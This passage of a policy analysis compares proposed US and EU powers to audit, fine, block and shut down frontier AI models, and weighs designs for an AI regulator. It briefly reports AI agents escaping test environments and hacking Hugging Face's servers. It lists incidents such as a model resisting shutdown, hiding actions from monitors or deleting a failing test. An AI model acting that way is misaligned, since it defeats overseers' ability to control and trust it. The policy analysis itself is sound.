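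Researchers have compared companies' documents with good practice and with their earlier promises. Three studies from 2025 give scores:

| Study | What the researchers scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | Twelve companies' frameworks, on 65 criteria from risk management in other industries | Scores from 8% to 35% |
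| Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* | Sixteen companies' public conduct, against eight promises | Average just over half; highest 83%, for OpenAI |
| Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Thirteen companies' disclosures, on 100 indicators | Average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |

None of these scores measures compliance with a law. Stelling and colleagues used demanding criteria, and a framework that scored 20% might still satisfy SB 53, which requires much less. More usefully, they found that a company could have reached 52% just by combining the best practices already in the twelve frameworks. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

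Wang and colleagues looked only at public evidence, a limitation that matters most for security. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the promise to protect model weights, but some may have had strong protections and kept them private, which is often sensible. Only a checker with inside access could tell those companies from ones that had done nothing. The fall in the transparency index also calls for some caution, because its third edition changed the indicators and added companies.

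A deadline is much easier to check than a vague promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a transparency pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but nobody could penalise it. Under SB 53, which requires a report by the time of deployment, the same delay would probably be a violation that anyone could prove by comparing the release and publication dates.

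### Would outside access endanger secrets and security?

A frontier developer's training methods are very valuable to its rivals, and an auditor who learns them might later work for one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would see even the trade secrets that a developer may redact from its published reports. Banks have long shown examiners confidential records on similar terms, and federal law makes it a crime for an examiner to disclose a borrower's name without permission. Such rules can't stop auditors from using what they remember in a new job, so it would be reasonable to also bar them from joining a competitor for a year or two.

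The security objection is stronger, because every new copy of a model's weights is another chance to steal them. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own machines and letting evaluators run their own test questions there, with no means of copying the model.

The evaluator then has to know that the model it tested is the one the public uses. A cryptographic hash can help. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one of the model's weights would almost certainly change it. The evaluator records the hash during the test and later compares it with the hash of the weights on the company's public servers. A match rules out a substitution, provided the evaluator can see that those servers run the file. The hash doesn't cover the instructions and filters that a company adds around a model, so an evaluator would have to check those separately.

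### Are there enough qualified auditors?

If six developers each needed a team of 20, the country would need only 120 auditors. But many of the people who could do the work already have jobs at the companies they would audit, or soon will. *Trust but Verify* had 13 writers, one of whom has since joined Anthropic and another California's Office of Emergency Services. A member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

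Congress could make better use of existing experts. Much of an audit consists of comparing records with promises, which accountants and security firms already know how to do. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialised parts of an assessment, such as biology tests, while remaining responsible for the whole. Illinois has given the profession time to grow by waiting until 2028. The EU's code of practice is more lenient and excuses a developer from using outside evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones. That is fair to a company that tried, but it gives companies little reason to help the profession grow.

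A shortage of methods may be more serious than a shortage of people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law relies on audits and severe-risk evaluations for which the methods don't yet exist. That is largely true of judgements about catastrophic risk, but much less true of audits that check whether a company kept its logs, isolated its tests and reported its incidents on time.

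In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) suggest stating openly how much confidence an audit deserves, using four levels of assurance. These range from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A law could require the lower levels now and the higher ones as the methods improve. Stating the level would also make it harder for a company to present a week of interviews as proof that its model is safe.

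## What could a government do to a developer that fails the standard?

The mildest response available to a government is to publish the auditor's finding. It can also fine the developer, order it to fix the fault, keep a model off the market or shut down one that is already running. People harmed by the model can sue for damages.

| Sanction | Example | Evidence needed | Who decides | How fast | How the developer can challenge it |
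|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | FRONTIER Act's yearly audit | A material departure from the safety framework | Auditor | Within 30 days of the audit report | By answering in public |
| Civil penalty | California's SB 53 | Proof of a violation | Court, after the attorney general sues | Months or years | In court |
| Corrective order | EU AI Act | A breach, or a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk | European Commission | No fixed deadline | In the EU courts |
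| Order not to release | Senate negotiators' draft | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Undecided | Undecided | In federal court |
| Emergency shutdown | FRONTIER Act | A preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Immediately | Hearing at the department, then federal court |
| Damages | Ordinary negligence law | Proof that carelessness caused the harm | Judge or jury | Usually years | In court |

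### Publicity and fines

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to publish a summary of its yearly compliance audit, along with a redacted copy that describes any material departure from its safety framework. Publicity can put pressure on a developer without a lawsuit, and it works best on a company with something to lose, such as one about to sell shares. A developer that leads the market may keep its customers anyway.

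California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*), and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figure but would count each day as a separate violation, so a 90-day breach could cost $90 million. The bill's penalty for operating without a current registration statement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that spends billions on AI.

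The European Union ties its fines to the size of the company. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For larger ones, treating a euro and a dollar as equal, the two systems compare like this:

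| Annual turnover | EU maximum | One $1 million state fine, as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30 million | 0.1% |
| 10 billion | 300 million | 0.01% |
| 400 billion | 12 billion | 0.00025% |

A fine deters a company that thinks only about money if:

chance of paying the fine × size of the fine > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a developer with 10 billion of turnover could release a model ten days early by skipping a required test. If each extra day brought in 2 million of profit, the developer would gain 20 million. A state fine of 1 million would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay. The EU maximum would deter it if the chance of paying were above about 7%.

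However, the Commission rarely imposes fines close to the maximum. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, but when the Commission fined Apple under it in April 2025, the fine was €500 million, less than 2% of the maximum. The same share of the maximum would be about 4 million for the developer in the example, which would not deter even a company that was certain to pay.

Growth also weakens a turnover-based fine, because the EU calculates the maximum from the previous financial year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be $138 million. By October 2026, according to a Tech Times UK headline, the company's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, or about $178 million a day.

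Small fines can still work for duties that cost developers little, such as publishing a model report on time. But a $1 million penalty gives a developer little reason to delay a valuable product or buy expensive security. An official finding of a violation may do more damage than the fine, because customers can read it and plaintiffs can cite it.

### Orders to fix a fault

The EU has the clearest power of this kind already in force. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about systemic risk, the Commission can also require safeguards, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can make any promises the provider offers there binding. A provider that ignores a required measure faces the 3% fine. It can challenge the decision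 in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but the decision stays in force during the case unless a court suspends it.

The FRONTIER Act sets a strict timetable for discussing repairs but imposes a much weaker duty to make them. A licensed verifier would send its report to a very large developer and to the under secretary of commerce at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. The developer would have to send its full reply to the Commerce Department by day 30. The under secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to check whether the developer had made the repairs.

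The bill leaves the duty to fix problems to later regulations. Until those take effect, a company could reply on time, disagree with the verifier and change nothing. To prevent this, Congress could let the under secretary turn a verifier's recommendation into a binding order with a deadline.

### Keeping a model off the market

Several bills would let the government examine a model before release but not block its release. Senator Warner's earlier bill, which gives the National Security Agency 21 days with a model, would not require the government's approval or make the company fix anything, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law has the same limit, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate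 each model before release but could not block one, and the developer could release the model if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore not delay releases, but it might check very little.

Government testing has some value even if the testers can't block a release. A company that released a model despite a written warning from them would be in a bad position if somebody were later hurt. The warning would also give officials grounds to use an emergency power, if they had one.

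The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a Senate bill, would bar a developer from deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the developer joined a Department of Energy testing programme. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the penalty as $1 million a day. Officials would only have to show that the company had broken the programme's rules, which is far easier than proving that a model is dangerous. But a developer could follow every rule and still have a dangerous model.

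The Senate negotiators' draft went further. It would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court, Stan reported from a Reuters account. The sources, Senate aides and others close to the talks, said the extent of the power was still under discussion. Within two weeks, the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold reported.

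The negotiators left open whether the government would need a judge's approval before blocking a model. If an official can block it first and the company then has to sue, the model stays off the market during the case. If the government has to persuade a judge first, the model may go on sale in the meantime. If the developer publishes the model's weights before the judge rules, blocking it would be useless because other people would already have copies.

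### Emergency shutdowns

Four proposals would let the government stop a model that is already in use.

| Proposal | What would trigger an order | Who decides | How the developer could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Hearing at the department, then federal court once the order is final |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident that has already happened | Homeland security secretary | Petition to the secretary within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days |
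| SAFE AI Act | A dangerous model; the sponsors have published only an outline | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | In court |

The FRONTIER Act, in the text before the US House of Representatives, has the most detailed procedure. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. An order might cover the whole model or only certain users, purposes or missing safeguards. In an urgent case the secretary could act on a preliminary view of the evidence and skip advance notice. Take a provisional order that reaches the developer on 1 June 2027:

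- By 11 June the developer can ask for an expedited hearing.
- By 11 July at the latest, the secretary must hold the hearing and decide. The government has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the secretary can choose the hearing officer.
- On 16 July the provisional order lapses unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on fresh findings.
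- Once there is a final order, the developer can ask the federal district court in Washington to set it aside as arbitrary or unlawful.

A model could therefore be out of use for 45 days before any judge considers whether it was dangerous. If the secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer could never challenge the evidence in court, although it could still bring a constitutional claim. The bill limits this tactic by barring a second provisional order on the same facts. Letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or two would protect developers better and need not delay the order.

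Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. Anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. That is probably the strongest deterrent in any of these proposals, because executives can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that nothing in the bill obliges the secretary to act on a warning, and that only the verifiers of very large developers, roughly five companies, have to send one. The essay adds that the bill gives officials no power to investigate, such as a right to demand documents. This is slightly overstated for the very large developers, because the under secretary could order new assessments and see the verifier's supporting material. But it is right about smaller frontier developers, and the secretary might have only the information a developer volunteered when deciding whether to stop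 its model.

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, starts by requiring companies to keep the ability to stop a model running, cut off users and suspend particular accounts. When writing the rules, officials would have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, as well as milder steps such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. This preparation is sensible because an order to shut down a model does little if the company can't carry it out quickly and safely.

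The bill lets the homeland security secretary give an order only after an incident has occurred outside structured testing. An incident means one of these:

- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
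- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last item is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should prevent a national shutdown over something so minor. But an order would have no expiry date, a petition wouldn't suspend it, and the petition would count as denied if the secretary didn't answer within five days. The developer would be better off than under the FRONTIER Act in one respect, because it could go to the appeals court immediately. The bill would also make the developer preserve the model's weights and activity records, which the state incident-reporting laws don't do. The maximum penalty for defying an order would be $20 million a day.

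Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. According to Tech Times UK, which drew on Politico's reporting, an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then go to the judge. It would be better to start the 72 hours when the evaluator notices the risk, because an evaluator that noticed it on the second day of a month-long assessment could otherwise wait more than four weeks before telling anyone.

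Requiring a judge to decide need not be slow, since federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. It also gives the developer a neutral decision before it loses its product. The draft's more worrying feature is that no other federal department or agency could suspend a model under the framework if the commerce secretary didn't want to act. Tom's Hardware reported that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico these were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

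The FRONTIER Act has a similar exclusivity clause, which binds even the president. The clause covers only actions that an official takes largely because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so an administration that wanted to avoid the Act's hearings could give another reason for acting, such as foreign policy. If Congress passed Lieu's bill as well, lawyers would have to work out whether an order about a past incident counts as an action against an imminent risk.

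### The two possible errors

A government with a stop power can stop a safe model or fail to stop a dangerous one. The first error costs the developer revenue and deprives its customers of a tool they may depend on. The second may cost lives. If C is the cost of stopping a safe model, D is the loss from leaving a dangerous one running, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous, stopping it makes sense when:

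p > C ÷ (C + D)

If a 45-day suspension costs $450 million and the feared loss is $10 billion, officials should act when they think the chance of danger is above about 4%. If the feared loss is $1 billion, that threshold rises to 31%. A narrower order that only blocked questions about biology and cost $45 million would bring it back down to 4%. Officials can therefore act on weaker evidence when an order disables only part of a model, and both House bills rightly allow such orders.

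The formula assumes that stopping the model prevents the whole loss, and nobody can estimate p with much confidence. Lawmakers still have to choose which error they would rather risk, and two examples show how much the proposals differ on this.

In the first, testers find before release that a model gives novices expert help with a pathogen. The Senate negotiators' power to block models judged unsafe would probably cover this. The FRONTIER Act could too, because it covers "impending" risks. Anthropic's draft would apply if a judge agreed that the harm was imminent, which could be hard to show without a known attacker. The AI Kill Switch Act would not apply, because nothing has happened yet.

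The second is the real hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, the government would have had to show that the escape put more than 50 people or $1 billion in property at imminent risk, which would have been difficult. Lieu's bill fits the case much better. OpenAI might have argued that the hack happened during structured testing, which the bill exempts. But the main kind of testing it exempts is red-teaming, which it describes as taking place in a "controlled environment", and another company's servers are not a controlled environment.

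If a government can act only after an incident, it will rarely be mistaken about whether something went wrong, but it will be too late to stop a danger that does its worst damage the first time. If it can act on imminent risk, it can intervene in time if the tests are good. A general power to block "unsafe" models would miss the fewest dangerous ones, but would also stop more safe ones and leave the most room for abuse. A combination would cover more cases than any single approach. Officials could impose narrow, short restrictions after an escape with no casualties, and reserve full shutdowns for risks above the catastrophic threshold.

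### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The US government did not need any of these laws to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. The Congressional Research Service confirms this step, but the details are less certain and come mainly from Mills, writing for the trade site Auton AI News.

In this account, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed an export licence for its Mythos and Fable models. The department had learned of a way around the models' safeguards that could give users unrestricted help with hacking. The licence requirement covered foreign nationals, even those working for Anthropic inside the United States, because American export law treats sharing controlled technology with them as an export. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide.

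Two weeks later the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies that used Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

The letter worked faster than most of the proposed powers would, but it required no public finding, set no expiry date and gave the company no hearing. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a developer can challenge one on little more than constitutional grounds. Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem, because American hackers could use the same flaw as foreign ones.

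In August, Senator Mark Warner and four Democratic colleagues pressed the administration about its oversight of new models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, called the administration's responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI "haphazard". The episode weakens the argument that the government can't stop models unless Congress passes a law giving it that power. Without such a law, officials may simply use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

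### Europe's planned investigations

The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report published on 4 December. The investigations would follow both companies' disclosures about escaped agents, and would be early tests of the powers the Commission gained in August.

The outcome may depend on whether the companies' tests are exempt from the AI Act. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The argument is weaker for any model that was already on sale when it escaped. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's drafters probably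 had planned trials in mind, but the Commission could argue that a test becomes real-world testing once the model is inside a third party's network.

If the exemption applies, neither the EU's 3% fine nor its power to withdraw models will apply to the kind of incident that has caused the most concern. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by explicitly covering development and internal use.

### Damages

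Lawsuits, such as the class action over the Hugging Face hack, don't require a new overseer and can compensate victims, which fines usually don't. In October 2026, a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A bill that Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed in March would also set new liability standards, as Mills notes.

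The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms as the backstop of a system like OpenAI's, as long as the law gives developers no blanket protection from lawsuits. The threat of having to pay damages can influence decisions that no inspector sees, and it doesn't depend on an official's willingness to act.

Proving the case would often be hard. If a terrorist used a model while making a weapon, the victims would have to show that the developer had been careless and that the model's help made a difference. The developer would reply that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. Much of the evidence would be in the developer's own logs, and the case could easily take years.

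A company also can't pay more than it has. Consider a developer with $50 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention. Nuclear power has the same problem. Congress makes American reactor operators carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, and it could require something similar of frontier developers. Insurers would then have a reason of their own to inspect the companies.

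The FRONTIER Act would leave ordinary negligence law in place for developers but protect their verifiers. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would accept a job in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill would protect even a grossly careless verifier, whose main risk would be losing its licence. A cap on damages would keep the risk insurable and still give verifiers a financial reason to be careful.

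## What kind of body would oversee developers?

Proposals in Washington differ on who should hold these powers. Some would give them to an office or board inside the Commerce Department, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new Cabinet department. Others call for a self-regulatory organisation (a private body that an industry runs under government supervision) or an independent board that would write standards for others to enforce.

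A single case makes them easier to compare. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. Its automated tests tried 10,000 times to get the model to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen and succeeded twice, a rate of 0.02%. An outside team of biologists tried 200 times and succeeded three times, a rate of 1.5%. The second rate is 75 times the first, although neither side has made a mistake. The developer says a novice would lack the biologists' skills, and the biologists reply that an attacker might have them.

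At present, the White House might well settle the matter. The administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, so the developer couldn't know in advance which result would count. Under the rival designs, the case might go like this:

| Design | Who would judge the dispute | The model on 1 June, if the dispute is still open |
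|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Board (Warner bill) | A board inside the Commerce Department | On sale, unless the board can order a delay |
| Office of AI Security (Trahan's update) | An evaluator that the government assigns | On sale, unless officials use an emergency power |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence (Sanders bill) | A Cabinet department | Held back, at least until the department opens |
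| Body modelled on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers | The body's own testers | On sale while taking part is voluntary |
| Independent standards board | Outside auditors | On sale, unless a regulator enforces the standard |

### Offices inside the government

The Warner bill's full name is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. On 29 September Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz objected, and a single objection defeats such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

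The bill's 45 days of access would help its AI Safety Board most in a case like this one. The developer would have to open the model to testing by 17 April, leaving time to repeat the attacks with novices and experts. If the board's members still disagreed, they could publish a split decision to show the public how uncertain the evidence was. But more testing doesn't settle who makes the final decision. Warner's separate July bill, which provides for an "Artificial Intelligence Risk Board" (Sen. Warner's office, 2026), left that decision to the company.

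Representative Lori Trahan has backed three designs in six months. The June draft relied on the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, led by a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to her office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. In July the FRONTIER Act proposed moving the work to a new under secretary, also appointed by the commerce secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical essay, objected that the bill had no section setting up the office, and that building a new one would make the bill's 180-day deadlines for new rules harder to meet. Trahan's November update proposes an Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. That answers the first objection but may worsen the delay, since the Senate can take months to confirm a nominee.

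Under Trahan's update, an evaluator the developer had not chosen would judge whether the model's safeguards were adequate. This is better than asking officials to choose between a company's test and its critics' test. The difficult case would be a finding that the safeguards were too weak but no catastrophe was imminent. If the update keeps July's procedure, the developer would have to respond to the finding but could probably release the model in the meantime.

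The Commerce Department may be the wrong place for any of these bodies, because it also promotes American business. Congress once had the Atomic Energy Commission both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained that the promotion had weakened the regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate body.

A new department would avoid that conflict. Sanders's bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Sanders also wants a pause until the department is in place, so the developer in the example would have to wait, however good its results were. Once the department opened, its officials might first have to decide whether the model counted as superintelligent. If it did, it would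 be banned regardless of the argument about pathogens.

An AI department could take a long time to start operating. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its functions about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but it did so by absorbing 22 existing agencies, and an AI department would have far less to absorb.

### How FINRA oversees stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave and keep doing that business.

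FINRA's staff draft a rule, often after asking firms and the public for comments, and its board approves the text. FINRA then files it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. The SEC publishes the proposal for comment and normally has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open a longer review. A contested rule can take up to 240 days. The SEC must approve any rule that is consistent with the securities laws, even if its officials would prefer a stricter one. However, it can amend FINRA's rules itself.

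Examiners inspect every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. They can demand records and testimony, and FINRA can expel people from the industry for refusing. If a firm disputes an alleged violation, a hearing officer and two panellists, who usually come from the industry, decide the case. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can remove its officers.

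### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examined the idea for the Council on Foreign Relations later that month in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen was previously the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

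Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. During the voluntary period, the developer in the example could ignore an unfavourable result. It could still do so afterwards if the rules required developers to have their models tested but didn't require the models to pass.

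FINRA is an awkward model for a decision about one product. It mostly checks whether firms have followed rules of conduct and doesn't judge whether the shares they sell are good investments. Its hearings and appeals can last years, whereas the developer needs an answer within weeks. FINRA also has so many members that a panellist doesn't have to come from a direct rival of the accused firm. There are only half a dozen frontier developers, so nearly every panellist from the industry would work for a company that gained from the delay.

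Nguyen and his co-authors think a body inspired by FINRA could work, and that the details matter more than the choice of model. They set six conditions:

- Different organisations should write the safety specifications, build the testing tools and run the evaluations. AI companies may pay for the tools, but no industry money should support the writing of the specifications.
- Any agreement should tie a company's funding to access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that the company can't quietly withdraw either.
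- The body needs rules for secret findings before it has any. It would publish unclassified ratings, give the developer confidential findings and keep details of dangerous capabilities classified.
- Evaluation should become a profession, with stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest.
- The body should certify processes and continuous monitoring, not one model on one day, and should admit that its early findings are provisional.
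- Allied governments and public-interest groups should have reserved seats, and assessments of matters such as privacy should have protected funding.

The rules on secrecy would be useful in the disputed case, because publishing the biologists' three successful attacks might be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Secrecy would be hard to combine with seats for allied governments, though, unless those members left the room when the most important findings were discussed.

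By certifying the process, the body would acknowledge how weak the tests are. It could confirm that the company had taken the biologists' result seriously and had a plan to monitor the model, but somebody would still have to answer the developer's question of whether a 1.5% failure rate was acceptable on 1 June.

In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", so they would reject a body in which companies set the standards. Supporters of the FINRA model can answer that the SEC reviews FINRA's rules, so the government makes the final decision. That only partly answers the objection, because a weak rule can still be consistent with the law, and whoever writes the first draft has a large advantage.

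### An independent standards board

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would keep the companies and the White House away from drafting the standards. In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, took this as a warning. Sanders's department, the Treasury's version of FINRA, and the option Senate majority leader John Thune favours, an office that could block releases, would all be run by a federal official the president could dismiss.

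Gadinis thinks companies already have much of what they need for oversight. METR, a research group that evaluates models, spent a month in the spring of 2026 with unreleased models from four developers. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases in its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019, including one in which it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But Gadinis thinks companies also need a written standard that they don't control and auditors who check them against it, and they can't supply either themselves.

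His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own bodies founded an international committee in London to write accounting standards, and they ran it themselves for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The board's members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009, but no control over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the standards. The United States has a similar board of its own, the Financial Accounting Standards Board.

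A board like this would help before the dispute began by defining how to count a successful attack and how skilled the attackers should be. Auditors could then check whether each team's test met the standard. But an accounting board can't punish a company that ignores it. American companies follow accounting standards because the SEC enforces them, and Gadinis says that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. His design would therefore keep the president out of drafting the standards but not out of enforcing them. It would still be useful, because an official who wanted to favour one company would have to depart from a published standard.

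A formally independent body can also give way under pressure. At a hearing in March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress told the American accounting board to relax its rules on valuing banks' assets, and the board did so three weeks later. Gaining independence can also be slow. The profession took 28 years to give up control of the London committee. Congress could shorten that process by writing the separation into law at the start.

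Gadinis's board would resolve the coalition's complaint that companies write their own rules, but it would not meet the demand in the coalition's letter that the government set the standards. A law could reconcile the board with that demand by letting a public agency adopt the board's standards and replace any that were too weak.

### Two overseers that already exist

New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has long experience of registering companies and reading their filings, which is most of what the RAISE Act requires the office to do. The office has no power to approve releases. In the disputed case, officials would receive the developer's documents, and the state could seek a penalty if the company had misrepresented the biologists' result, but the model would already be on sale.

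OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, of July's escape from its test environment, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission could evaluate the disputed model itself and restrict sales if it found a serious risk. A panel of independent scientists can also formally alert the office to a dangerous model. Congress could usefully copy this alert system, because it gives outside experts such as the biologists an official way to raise concerns. The AI Office's weakness is that, like the Commerce Department, it must also promote the industry it supervises.

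Under the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer doesn't face a separate decision in each of the 27 member countries. The United States has not settled whether developers would have one supervisor or several.

### One national rule or a national minimum?

Congress can set a federal minimum that states may exceed, as it does with the minimum wage, or a single rule that replaces state rules, as it does with radiation safety at nuclear power plants. Suppose Congress gave developers five days to report a safety incident. If that were a minimum, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and California's 15-day limit would matter little because the federal report would be due first. If it were a single rule, developers would have two more days to report than New York's law allows.

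The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but let them regulate use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

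Development and deployment are hard to separate in practice. A state rule requiring a model to pass a test before release concerns deployment, but the developer has to do the work during development. The three frontier laws also contain duties that begin at release, but Trahan's office expected the draft to absorb them.

Critics objected to how the draft would preempt state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a floor for state laws into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

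The sponsors narrowed the FRONTIER Act's preemption of state law in July after seven weeks of consultation, according to Capitol Releases, but the bill would still have displaced the three frontier laws. Trahan has since moved further, and she and Representative Don Beyer now favour a federal minimum that states may exceed.

In a news release quoted by Maui Now, the White House said that its framework could succeed only if "applied uniformly across the United States", and that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. But a president can't repeal state laws by executive order. Trump's December 2025 order instead threatened to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws. Senator Brian Schatz and other Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, a bill to stop the order from taking effect. On the day of the Joint Commitment, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady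 hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Without legislation, the state laws that the White House opposes will probably stay in force.

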